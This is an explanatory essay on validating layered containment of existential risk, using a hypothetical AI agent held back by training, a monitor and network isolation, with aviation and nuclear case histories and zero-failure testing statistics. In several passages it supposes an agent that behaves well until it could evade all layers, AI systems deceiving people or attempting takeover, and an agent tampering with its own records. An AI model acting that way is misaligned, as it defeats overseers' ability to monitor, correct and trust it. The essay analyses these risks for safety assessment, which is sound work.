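# Validating layered containment of existential risk without learning from failures

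## What it means to validate containment when failure cannot be survived

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by how many people a disaster would affect and whether they could recover from it. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global, but he called it endurable because humanity could rebuild afterwards. He reserved the new term for disasters that are both global and final. His candidates included nuclear war, engineered viruses and a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals.

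The usual plan for containing an existential risk is a series of layers, each meant to stop whatever gets past the ones before it. Engineers call this defence in depth, and its aim is that no single failure should be enough to cause a disaster. Most industries that rely on it, including aviation and nuclear power, have improved their layers by investigating accidents and changing whatever caused them, which is possible only if people survive to do so. Where the failure of every layer at once would be an existential disaster, people need another kind of evidence about whether the layers work, and they have to gather it before the only event that would test all of them together.

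### Layers, demands and holes

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks on its own by operating other software. Suppose one could do irreversible harm, and three layers hold it back. Its training makes it tend to decline harmful actions. A second program, the monitor, reads what the agent does and can halt it. The computers the agent runs on have no connection to outside networks, so an action that gets past the training and the monitor still reaches nothing that matters. The operators aim for at most one joint failure of the three layers in a million demands.

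A demand is an occasion on which a layer has to act, and the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the layer fails on a randomly chosen demand. It is easy to miss that the three layers do not face the same demands. The trained conduct faces one whenever a harmful action lies open to the agent. The monitor faces one only when the training has already given way, and the isolation only when both have. If the goal counts demands on the whole arrangement, starting from the first layer, the chance of a joint failure is a product:

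P(all three fail) = P(conduct fails) × P(monitor fails, given that conduct failed) × P(isolation fails, given that both failed)

If each factor is 1 in 100, the product is one in a million, which meets the operators' goal. But the second factor applies only when an agent's training has already failed, and a monitor that catches 99 in 100 ordinary slips may do much worse then. Multiplying the three ordinary pfds gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, which is a strong assumption.

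The goal is also less strict than it sounds. An agent that meets a thousand such occasions a day will meet a million in under three years. If the chance of joint failure is exactly one in a million each time, the chance of at least one joint failure over that period is about 63 per cent. Because nobody would survive even one, the number of demands matters as much as the pfd.

Engineers verify a layer by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by gathering evidence that it gives the protection claimed for it in the conditions it will meet. A layer can pass every verification test without giving that protection. For example, if the monitor's specification requires it to halt the agent within one second of an alert, an engineer can verify that with a stopwatch. To validate the monitor, she needs evidence that alerts will come when an agent is working towards irreversible harm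 by a route that nobody thought to write into the specification.

People often picture defence in depth as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer, and its holes are weaknesses that move and change size over time. An accident happens when the holes briefly line up. The picture grew out of the work of the psychologist James Reason. His 1990 paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, describes a "trajectory of opportunity" through several defences. Reason distinguished active failures, which do damage at once and usually come from operators, from latent failures, which designers, managers and maintenance staff leave behind and which can lie dormant for years. He drew on an industry analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. At least 92 per cent of these were human-made,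 but operators had initiated only about 8 per cent.

Latent failures make layered containment hard to judge from outside. At Chernobyl, the plan for a test required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and during the night they disabled the reactor's other defences too, though the layers still existed on paper. Reason also thought that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it, because a flaw in one layer does no harm while the next layer holds and so can go unnoticed. He judged accident reports, the feedback that nearly every organisation already collects, to be "too little and too late" in most cases. He wanted indicators of latent failure that managers could read in advance, and he conceded that his whole approach would fail if investigators could recognise such failures only after an accident. That is most of the problem for existential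 risks, because latent failures have to be found before an accident that nobody would survive to investigate.

### Why trial and error is said to be closed

Bostrom wrote that with existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argued that people have faced floods, epidemics, car crashes and wars many times, and that trial and error has shaped both their institutions and their feelings about these dangers. They have no such experience of existential disasters, so they would have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before seeing any harm.

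Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because risk depends on what people know at the time, and they could not yet rule out that outcome. They had to rely on theory to judge whether the test was safe, because the only full trial was the detonation itself.

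The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought this kind of reasoning was itself dangerous. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a scientific magazine written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the rule he saw behind calls to stop nuclear power: "No trials without guarantees against error". He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and their faults disappear as experience accumulates. A society that permits fewer trials therefore ends up with more uncorrected error, and it loses safety as well as the technology's other benefits. A guarantee is also impossible, because proving that no harm will occur requires ruling out one hypothetical after another, and the harms that might happen are endless compared with those that have.

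Wildavsky distinguished two ways of coping with harm, which he called anticipation (preventing it) and resilience (overcoming it after it occurs). He wanted a balance between them and worried that anticipation was using up the resources that resilience needs. He also expected anticipation to concentrate decisions in large organisations whose uniform response would be both late and wrong. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he still held that resilience is usually the better strategy, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

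That concession covers the three-layer agent, because resilience depends on recovering after a failure. In Wildavsky's account of progress, a first generation suffers from its mistakes and a second benefits from them, but an existential failure leaves no second generation. His objection still holds in two respects. First, refusing a technology has downsides, including the loss of lives it would have saved, and an argument for refusal has to count them. Second, Wildavsky warned, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left". Anybody who wants to validate containment without failures should take that warning seriously, since theory can miss the same things that the designers missed.

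Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, drew a middle course between the two positions from the history of American regulation. To find out why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States, they studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They concluded that for trial and error to work well, the effects of an error must be bearably mild and intelligible feedback must arrive reasonably soon. Their cases met neither condition easily. Persuasive evidence of the harm done by the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and regulators faced more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use.

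The regulators had changed the conditions under which errors happened, often without having a name for what they were doing. In the sequence Morone and Woodhouse describe, regulators first protect against the worst outcome, using pessimistic assumptions. They then reduce the uncertainty by running tests and paying close attention to small mishaps, giving priority to the gravest possibilities. As knowledge grows, they tighten or loosen the original precautions. Morone and Woodhouse's model case is research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from one organism into another. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required physical and biological containment for all others, so that an organism would be unlikely to escape the laboratory or establish itself outside. Researchers then ran worst-case experiments with reassuring results,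 and over the following years the Institutes dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules.

Reactors fitted the sequence less well, although regulators began in the same way. A deliberate meltdown at a remote site would have been a real test, but it would have shown only one of the many courses a meltdown can take, so engineers ran small experiments on parts of the problem instead. No realistic test existed for the atmosphere.

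This is good advice for anyone whose containment works. In the recombinant DNA case, researchers relied on containment while they studied organisms whose risks were unknown. Operators who need to validate the containment itself have no outer containment to protect them if it fails. They can usefully test the monitor while the isolation holds, but they cannot safely let all three layers fail to see what happens. The DNA research of the 1970s caused no known illness, but that record does not settle how well the laboratories would have contained a deadly organism. Morone and Woodhouse argued that deliberate strategy had helped keep the United States free of catastrophe, but they first listed luck and harm that had not yet surfaced as possible explanations.

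### The dispute over critical tries

The same disagreement has come up in the debate about advanced AI, where it concerns the "critical try", an attempt that cannot be repeated if it fails. A critical try is different from a deadline. Suppose an asteroid is years away and engineers have time to send several missions to deflect it. If the first mission fails, they can use what they learn to improve the second. But if they rely on a shield close to the Earth that bears no load until the asteroid arrives, they face a critical try, however early they finish building it.

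Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for some two decades, holds that humanity's first encounter with a machine able to kill everyone will be a critical try. He argues that a theory of how to survive such a machine can rest only on experiments that do not kill everyone when they go wrong. The systems in those experiments are therefore weaker, and a weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win. So the first encounter differs from the experiments in the respect that matters, which is whether the system could win. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to learn whether to trust them with a billion, when the borrower can tell the two occasions apart.

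In 2026 Yudkowsky added three historical cases, each chosen against a familiar reassurance.

The first concerns the hope of repairing things later. The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years. Its designers expected it might need changes, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 ground controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive nothing more, including a correction.

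The loss of Mars Observer suggests that testing and well-understood theory can still miss a way for a system to fail. NASA launched the probe in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Propellant vapours most likely leaked past valves during the eleven months of flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the probe brought its propulsion system back into use. The engineers understood the relevant physics very well, and they had earlier probes to learn from and vacuum chambers to test in, but no chamber on the ground reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

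The third case, the Maginot Line, shows that gradual failure helps only if defenders can correct their mistakes faster than the damage spreads. France began building these fortifications in 1929, based on the lessons of the First World War. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, which French planners had expected to slow an attack long enough for them to bring up troops. The invasion took weeks and involved many separate fights, and France could have survived losing many of them. But it had no time to learn from the first division that crossed the border and build a better line before the next one arrived.

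Some of the cases are stronger evidence than others. Thorough testing on the ground could probably have caught the Viking fault, so that case shows more about the fragility of a single repair channel than about dangers that nobody can discover in advance. The Maginot Line was partly meant to push an attack north into Belgium, where mobile armies would meet it, and it did this better than the popular story suggests. Germany also had only one try, and its attack worked, so having one try does not make failure likely without some other source of difficulty, such as novelty or an opponent. Yudkowsky picked three failures, but a fair estimate of how often preparation suffices would have to count successes too, such as Viking 1's landing on Mars and its years of operation there before the fatal update.

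Most of the replies came in 2022, after Yudkowsky had published an earlier list of reasons to expect disaster. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022), who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), accused him of conflating two claims. The first is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and the second is that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Sam Marks, another researcher, objected that talk of a first critical try plays down the tries that are not critical. He argued that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, and that each clumsy attempt is a chance to study the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point about failures short of existential catastrophe. For example,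 people might catch AI systems trying to take over.

Yudkowsky does not hold the second claim, at least not in that form. His 2022 list already granted that weaker systems can yield all sorts of information, and he says that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the experience of earlier probes. Both sides therefore accept that there is a critical try and that learning can happen before it. They disagree about how much of that learning will still be true when the critical try comes. Neither side has measured this, and historical analogy cannot provide the figure.

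The quantity depends largely on whether the fatal kind of failure has a mild early form. If a badly trained agent tries forbidden actions as soon as it can conceive of them, the monitor will catch many feeble attempts and the operators will learn from each one. If the agent instead behaves well until it judges that it could get past all three layers, the operators will see the same long, quiet record they would see from a safe agent. The quantity also depends on how many things change at once between the last survivable try and the critical one. A new model in a new setting with wider permissions resembles its predecessors less than the same model with one extra permission does. Some tools could also change the quantity. For example, a reliable way of reading an agent's intentions from its internal workings would turn certain critical failures into ordinary ones by exposing them before they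 were complete.

People have asked whether a particle accelerator could set off a process that destroys the Earth, and no one can settle the question by letting that happen. Bostrom reports the reassuring argument that cosmic rays collide in nature at far higher energy densities than present accelerators reach. He also points out that something other than energy density may matter, and that a future experiment may combine the relevant factors in a way that nature has not. The natural collisions are informative only to the extent that they resemble those in the new experiment. The operators of the agent face the same problem with all their evidence, whether it is a long run without failures, a hired attacker's report or another industry's experience. They have to ask what each piece of evidence lets them infer about a joint failure that nobody has ever observed.

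## How aviation and nuclear power learn from accidents

Commercial aviation is the standard example of accident-driven iteration, or improving a design by learning from its real failures. Airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. John Downer, in a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, wrote that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents in the whole decade from 2016 to 2025, for a fleet of large jets that made 33 million flights in 2025 alone. (The count leaves out Chinese and former Soviet jets, and also the Air India crash of June 2025, whose cause investigators had not yet determined.)

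### The loop in the Comet accidents

Aviation learns from accidents in a loop of five steps. Airliners fly in ordinary service, one fails, investigators work out why, engineers and regulators change what failed, and manufacturers keep the rest of the design stable enough that the change still applies. The de Havilland Comet illustrates all five steps, and also what happens when people change a design before they know why it failed.

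The Comet was the first pressurised jet airliner. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its day, so its cabin had to hold a pressure difference about 50 per cent greater than usual. Each flight stretches and relaxes the skin of a pressurised cabin, and after enough flights the metal can crack, a process called fatigue. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland's designers knew they were working beyond previous experience. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and the company tested to twice the working pressure. Both the company and the British airworthiness authority believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

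The de Havilland Comet began passenger flights on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court blamed the storm, which is still the official cause. On 10 January 1954 a second Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline took the fleet out of service while de Havilland modified every part it could imagine being responsible, from the flying controls to the turbine blades. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, records that the company considered fatigue in the wings but not in the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

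After Naples the authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate, and investigators submerged a complete fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into it to simulate flights. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights, and after another 1,830 simulated ones it split at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window. The investigators then used a scale model to estimate where the decisive piece of the Elba aircraft had fallen, and searchers found it within hours. It was a section of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials, and it showed clear signs of fatigue. The Elba aircraft broke first at this part of the roof, although popular accounts usually blame the passenger windows, which had the same dangerous shape.

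The investigation also explained why the company's tests had been misleading. In 1953 de Havilland had put a test fuselage through 16,000 pressure cycles before it cracked, well beyond the 10,000 flights it expected a Comet to make. But it had earlier pressurised the same fuselage to twice the working level, and this overload had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. Comets in service had never had this treatment, and they were lasting only about 1,000 flights.

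In 1956 British regulators began requiring fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that had not been through earlier strength tests. The lesson is very narrow, and it is hard to see how anybody would have thought of it without the Comet accidents. It still applied to later jets because they too were pressurised metal tubes that flew high. Much of the benefit went to de Havilland's competitors, since the next Comet did not carry passengers until four years after the grounding, when Boeing and others were bringing out their own jets.

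Engineers still did not fully understand fatigue after learning from the Comet. Boeing divided the skin of its 737 into ten-inch panels bounded by straps, so that a crack would make one panel flap open and release the pressure gently. In 1988 a 737 of Aloha Airlines lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Salt water had seeped between the metal sheets and corroded them, stress on the rivets had started fatigue cracks, and the straps failed to contain the damage. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, called this an "epistemic accident", meaning one that follows from an engineering belief that was logical and well founded but wrong. The straps were a containment layer, and they were in service for about twenty years before anyone saw this weakness.

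### What an airliner's certificate rests on

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) disputes an argument sometimes made in the nuclear industry, that if engineers can build safe airliners, they can build safe reactors. The paper starts with how airliners are certified. Before a new airliner may carry passengers in the United States, its manufacturer has to show that each safety-critical system will average more than a billion flying hours between failures. Nobody can test for that, because a single system would have to run for over 114,000 years. Engineers instead test the parts and multiply their chances of failure in a model that assumes the parts fail independently.

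Downer thinks such calculations cannot support the claim. A test always differs from real service, and engineers have no complete list of the differences that matter. To test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, they run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture, and they still disagree about the right species, number and speed. The model also has problems. Birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on another more likely. Doubts of this size hardly matter for a machine that may fail once in a hundred uses, but they can easily undermine a claim about failure rates over a billion hours.

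Yet airliners have turned out about as reliable as their certificates claim. Downer's explanation is that regulators rely on the previous aircraft's record rather than on the calculations. They check that the proposed changes will not make the aircraft worse, and expect the new one to do about as well. This works only because new airliners are so similar to old ones. Manufacturers waited to adopt electronic flight controls and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised to save weight and fuel. On this account, a close predecessor with a long record is enough to predict an airliner's reliability, but improving it also requires engineers to investigate failures, and the lessons are often too specific to apply to a new design.

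The service record is a little weaker than Downer suggests. By the end of 2025, the large jets in Boeing's count had flown a combined 1.97 billion hours. Any one type has flown only part of that, so its record cannot confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours for a single system. The record is more informative about whole aircraft. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) covers 186 hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond economic repair) in the decade to 2003, and investigators had established the cause of 136. They attributed 19 of these mainly to the aircraft rather than to the crew, the weather or maintenance. At about two hours a flight, that is roughly one loss in 18 million flying hours. The certificates imply one loss in ten million hours if an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, the number regulators have traditionally assumed,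 and each occurs once in a billion hours. So the record supports the claim for whole aircraft, but nobody has checked most of the individual failure rates behind it.

### Concorde and the 737

Downer uses Concorde as an example of what happens when engineers depart from familiar designs. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed a new wing shape, special alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. One crashed, in July 2000. Downer notes that Concorde made about 50,000 flights in total, while the Boeing 737 made 232 million over the same period.

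Neither figure seems right. The 2004 summary gives the number of hull losses and the loss rate for each aircraft type, and dividing the losses by the rate gives the number of flights.

| Aircraft, to the end of 2003 | Hull losses | Losses per million flights | Implied flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 1 | 11.36 | 88,000 |
| 737-100 and -200 | 72 | 1.33 | 54 million |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 17 | 0.37 | 46 million |

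This method gives no count for newer 737s, which had suffered no losses by then, but they had been flying for only a few years, so the total for the 737 is probably a little over 100 million. Downer's figure would be more than half of the 430 million flights made by all the jets in the summary. *Statistics*, an undated table from the website AirDisaster.com, lists 76 million flights for the 737 and 80,000 for Concorde. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* puts that airline's own Concorde flights at just under 50,000, so Downer's lower Concorde figure probably leaves out Air France, whose aircraft was the one that crashed.

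His conclusion still holds after the correction. Concorde's loss rate was about nine times that of the oldest 737s and thirty times that of the next generation. But a rate based on one crash is very uncertain. If Concorde had been as safe as the oldest 737s, it would have had about a one in nine chance of at least one loss in 88,000 flights.

The details of the accident are better evidence than the rate. It began when a tyre burst on take-off and debris struck a fuel tank. Himal's *The Concorde and the Nuclear Reactor*, published after the crash, noted that tyres had burst on four Concorde take-offs between 1979 and 1981. The engines also shared housings, an arrangement that regulations forbid on other airliners and that Downer lists as a contributing factor. The authorities grounded the aircraft for more than a year and required extensive modifications only after the crash. With so few Concordes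 flying, there were few incidents to learn from, and the warnings that did occur were not enough to prevent the crash.

### A new layer inside an old design

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, seemed like the safest sort of new airliner because it was an update of a familiar one. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier versions, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On each flight, MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and the crew was the next layer of protection. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that was moving the tail.

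In September 2019, US accident investigators examined this assumption and found that Boeing had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. A failed sensor also sets off warnings about stalling, airspeed and altitude, so real crews would have to find the cause amid several alarms. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had not validated this layer, because it had tested the pilots' response to an easier problem than the one they would face in the aircraft.

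In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA and Boeing reminded pilots of the correct procedure, which was to switch off the motor that moves the tail and then move the tail by hand. Boeing began to revise the software, and the aircraft kept flying. The FAA's own analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. Until the fix was ready, safety depended on the pilots' response, the layer that had just failed. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault. They switched off the motor but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying, so they turned the power back on. All 157 people on board died.

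Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted twenty months. The revised software compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each event, and pilots now practise the failure in a simulator. Those changes addressed the fault, but only after a second crash. The design was also slow to draw attention. UnHerd, retelling an account in the *New Yorker*, describes how blame fell first on the pilots, then on the airlines and finally on Boeing.

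In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, which separates them from accidents like Aloha's. He also observes that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a light modification of an earlier design. That judgement determines how much of the earlier aircraft's record carries over to the new one. Decades of 737 flights were good evidence about the MAX's fuselage but not about MCAS, which the earlier 737s did not have.

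### Few reactors and many designs

Nuclear engineers have much less experience to learn from. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. Running without a break, they would accumulate 3.5 million hours in a year, while the world's large jets flew 78 million hours in 2025. Downer argues that even if all 400 reactors had run since the start of the nuclear age without an accident, the record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require.

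Reactors also differ from one another more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water under pressure, some let the water boil, and others use gas or heavy water. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to the earthquakes and floods expected at the site. One reactor's performance is therefore a poor guide to another's, and nuclear regulators have to rely on the tests and models that aviation regulators only appear to rely on.

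The accidents that have happened still allow a rough estimate of how often meltdowns occur. Downer cites one calculation that puts the observed rate between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 3,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and another that puts it at 1 in 3,000. With 400 reactors, the first range would mean a meltdown somewhere every three to nine years. The rate depends on definitions, such as whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 count as one accident. Even the lowest of these rates, though, is several times the 1 in 20,000 that the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated in 1975.

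### What Three Mile Island changed

The nuclear accident with the best-documented lessons happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow, as summarised by Downer, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves controlling the flow of cold water into the cooling system. Backup valves should have taken over, but somebody had left them closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened as intended, although Downer writes that it failed to open. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed that it had closed and that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly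 all the radioactive material, which is why people could learn so much from the accident with so little harm to health.

A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and operators there had made the same mistake. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but the warning never reached them.

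A presidential commission concluded that the main problems lay with people and organisations more than with equipment, and the reforms largely reflected this. Operators had trained mostly for large, single failures. After the accident, utilities bought simulators that copied their own control rooms, and the industry set up an academy to accredit training. Under new emergency procedures, operators were to act on symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that they could keep the core cool before they knew what had broken. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required utilities to review the layout of their control rooms, gather the most important readings on one display, and install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open.

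The utilities also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect one another's plants and circulate reports of what went wrong, so that the next warning like Davis-Besse's would reach everyone. The 180 event reports that Reason drew on in his work on latent failures came from this system.

These reforms are the best evidence for the industry's reply to Downer that lessons from one reactor do transfer to others. A misleading indicator light or training that neglects small leaks can endanger a reactor of any design. Some countries also have more uniform reactors than his account suggests. France built 58 pressurised-water reactors in a few standard series. When its national utility found cracks in the safety pipework of one plant in late 2021, it checked the sister plants, much as an airline would check its fleet, and found more cracks.

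Downer accepts that some lessons are general, but he argues that aviation's lessons are often much more detailed, such as how metal fatigues between particular rivets in damp, salty air. Few reactors, he says, share such details. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different layers. The industry learned a lot from Three Mile Island about operators, who work in similar ways everywhere, but less about hidden structural flaws in reactors that were built differently.

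The American record since then is encouraging but short. About a hundred reactors have run for some 47 years, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years, without another core melt. If the true rate were still 1 in 3,000 reactor-years, a run that long without a melt would happen by chance more than one time in five.

### Whether old accidents count against new designs

After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those reactors differed from plants elsewhere. Formal reliability studies leave out past accidents for the same reason. Downer replies that if an old reactor's accident is irrelevant to a new design, then so are all the years in which old reactors ran safely.

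The industry has a point. An accident should count for less once engineers have found and repaired the fault that caused it, and nobody counts the Comet's crashes against a modern Airbus. But modern airliners have flown many millions of hours since the Comet's faults were found, and that record shows that the repair worked. A new reactor has no such record. If its designers set aside the old accidents, they have only tests and calculations, the evidence Downer trusts least.

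An accident should count against a new design to the extent that the design shares what went wrong. Few reactors outside the former Soviet Union share the physics that made the Chernobyl reactor unstable at low power, so that part of the accident is weak evidence about them. But operators at any plant might disable safety systems to complete a test, so that part is relevant to other reactors too. People who claim that an accident's lessons transfer to a new design have already accepted that the design shares something with the one that failed.

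### The conditions for the loop, applied to an AI agent

Aviation's success has depended on open investigation, stable designs, many similar aircraft and failures that the industry could survive. The AI agent held back by its training, a monitor and an isolated network meets some of these conditions much better than others.

An AI agent's failure may be easier to investigate than an air crash. The Elba inquiry had to search the seabed for months, whereas the agent's operators can record everything it does and often run it again from the same starting point. They will usually learn what it did, but learning why its training failed is harder, and an agent that can tamper with its own records could leave them with a false account. Operators also have to share what they find, because a company that keeps its AI incidents entirely to itself can learn only from its own failures. The historian Peter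 Galison points out that the background file of every crash the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates is open to inspection, and some files run to thousands of pages. The nuclear institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential so that members will be frank, but it circulates the lessons among them.

A stable design is the condition that AI developers find easiest to break. When operators replace the agent with a newly trained model, the old model's good behavior becomes weak evidence about the new one. The monitor's record also becomes weaker evidence, even if the monitor hasn't changed, because a different agent may misbehave in ways that look different. The isolated network can stay the same through many changes of model, but a more capable agent may find routes out that earlier ones never tried. To build a record like an airliner's, operators would have to keep one model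 for years and change one thing at a time. Aircraft manufacturers accept such delays partly because a reputation for crashes can ruin them.

Operators can run thousands of identical copies, which lets them gain experience with the first layer quickly. Experience builds up most slowly for the last layer, whose failure would be final, because each layer faces only the demands that earlier layers fail to stop. If there are a thousand occasions for harm a day and each layer achieves the hoped-for failure rate of 1 in 100, the monitor faces ten demands a day and the isolation faces one every ten days. By the time the training has met a million demands, the isolation has met about a hundred.

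The layers divide in the same way by whether people would survive their failure. If the training fails and the monitor catches the agent, the operators can investigate and improve both. If the monitor fails too and the isolation holds, they are in roughly the position of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, with their confidence seriously damaged and a great deal to study. They can also test the isolation with an agent that could do no real harm if it escaped, but they could learn nothing from its failure to contain an agent capable of causing an existential disaster. With a pfd of 1 in 100, the isolation would on average fail once in its first hundred demands, and until it failed the operators would have only the record of the times it held.

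## How much failure-free testing can prove

A record of a hundred demands without a failure limits how unreliable the isolation can plausibly be, but the limit is looser than most people expect and depends on several assumptions about the tests.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose a layer has a pfd of p, and testers give it n independent demands drawn from its operational profile, the mix of demands it will meet in real use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

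(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any larger p would make the clean run even less likely, so testers say with 95 per cent confidence that the pfd is below 3/n. For the isolation's hundred demands, the bound is about 3 per cent, roughly three times the 1 in 100 the operators hoped for. They would need 299 clean tests to support 1 in 100, and about 3 million to support one in a million.

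Asking for 99 per cent confidence raises the 3 to 4.6. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a program that handles 4,602 demands without failure, which supports a claim, with that confidence, that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000. They require that the testers recognise every failure and that each kind of demand come up as often in testing as it will in service.

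The 95 per cent describes the testing procedure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that it means a system worse than the bound has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that a system which passed has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the bound. If a hundred monitors all fail once in fifty demands and each is tested 149 times, about five will pass every test, even though they are as poor as the rest.

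A single failure can roughly double the testing needed to support a claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reproduces figures from Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who calculated how much testing a claim needs if the tester begins by treating every probability of failure on demand as equally plausible. A claim that requires 4,602 demands if none fails requires 9,229 if one does. Littlewood and Wright also found that fixing the fault and restarting the count at zero is less cautious than it looks. It is safer to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

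Testing the operators' overall goal of one joint failure in a million demands would take 3 million failure-free demands, or about eight years at a thousand a day. A system that fails at exactly that rate has a 95 per cent chance of failing during the run, because the run's length is chosen to give such a system only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. If the failure would be fatal, nobody can use live operation as the test. Testing three layers separately, each with a pfd of 1 in 100, would take only about 900 tests, but the results would support the overall goal only if the layers fail independently.

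### Where testing runs out

Two papers published in 1993 dealt with requirements like aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flying hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote one, and the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote the other. By the rule above, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for ten thousand machines running at once.

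Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method avoids the need for an infeasible amount of testing. Some models extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and remove faults, but these still require far too much testing. Engineers can also write several programs that do the same job and vote on the result, which greatly improves reliability if the programs fail independently. But showing that they do, at this level of reliability, would also take too much testing to be feasible.

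Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little a long clean record says about the future when there is nothing else to go on. Suppose a system fails at some constant but unknown rate r, so that it survives for time t with probability e^(−rt). Somebody with little prior knowledge treats every rate as equally plausible. Adding up the chance of surviving for time t over all possible rates gives

∫ e^(−rt) dr = 1/t

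and doing the same for time 2t gives 1/(2t). Of all the ways to have survived for t, then, half also survive for 2t. A system that has run for ten years without a failure has an even chance of running for another ten. The same reasoning with separate demands gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that a system with n clean demands will handle m more. After 4,602 clean demands, Salako and Muhammad's figures imply a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 46 and an 82 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand.

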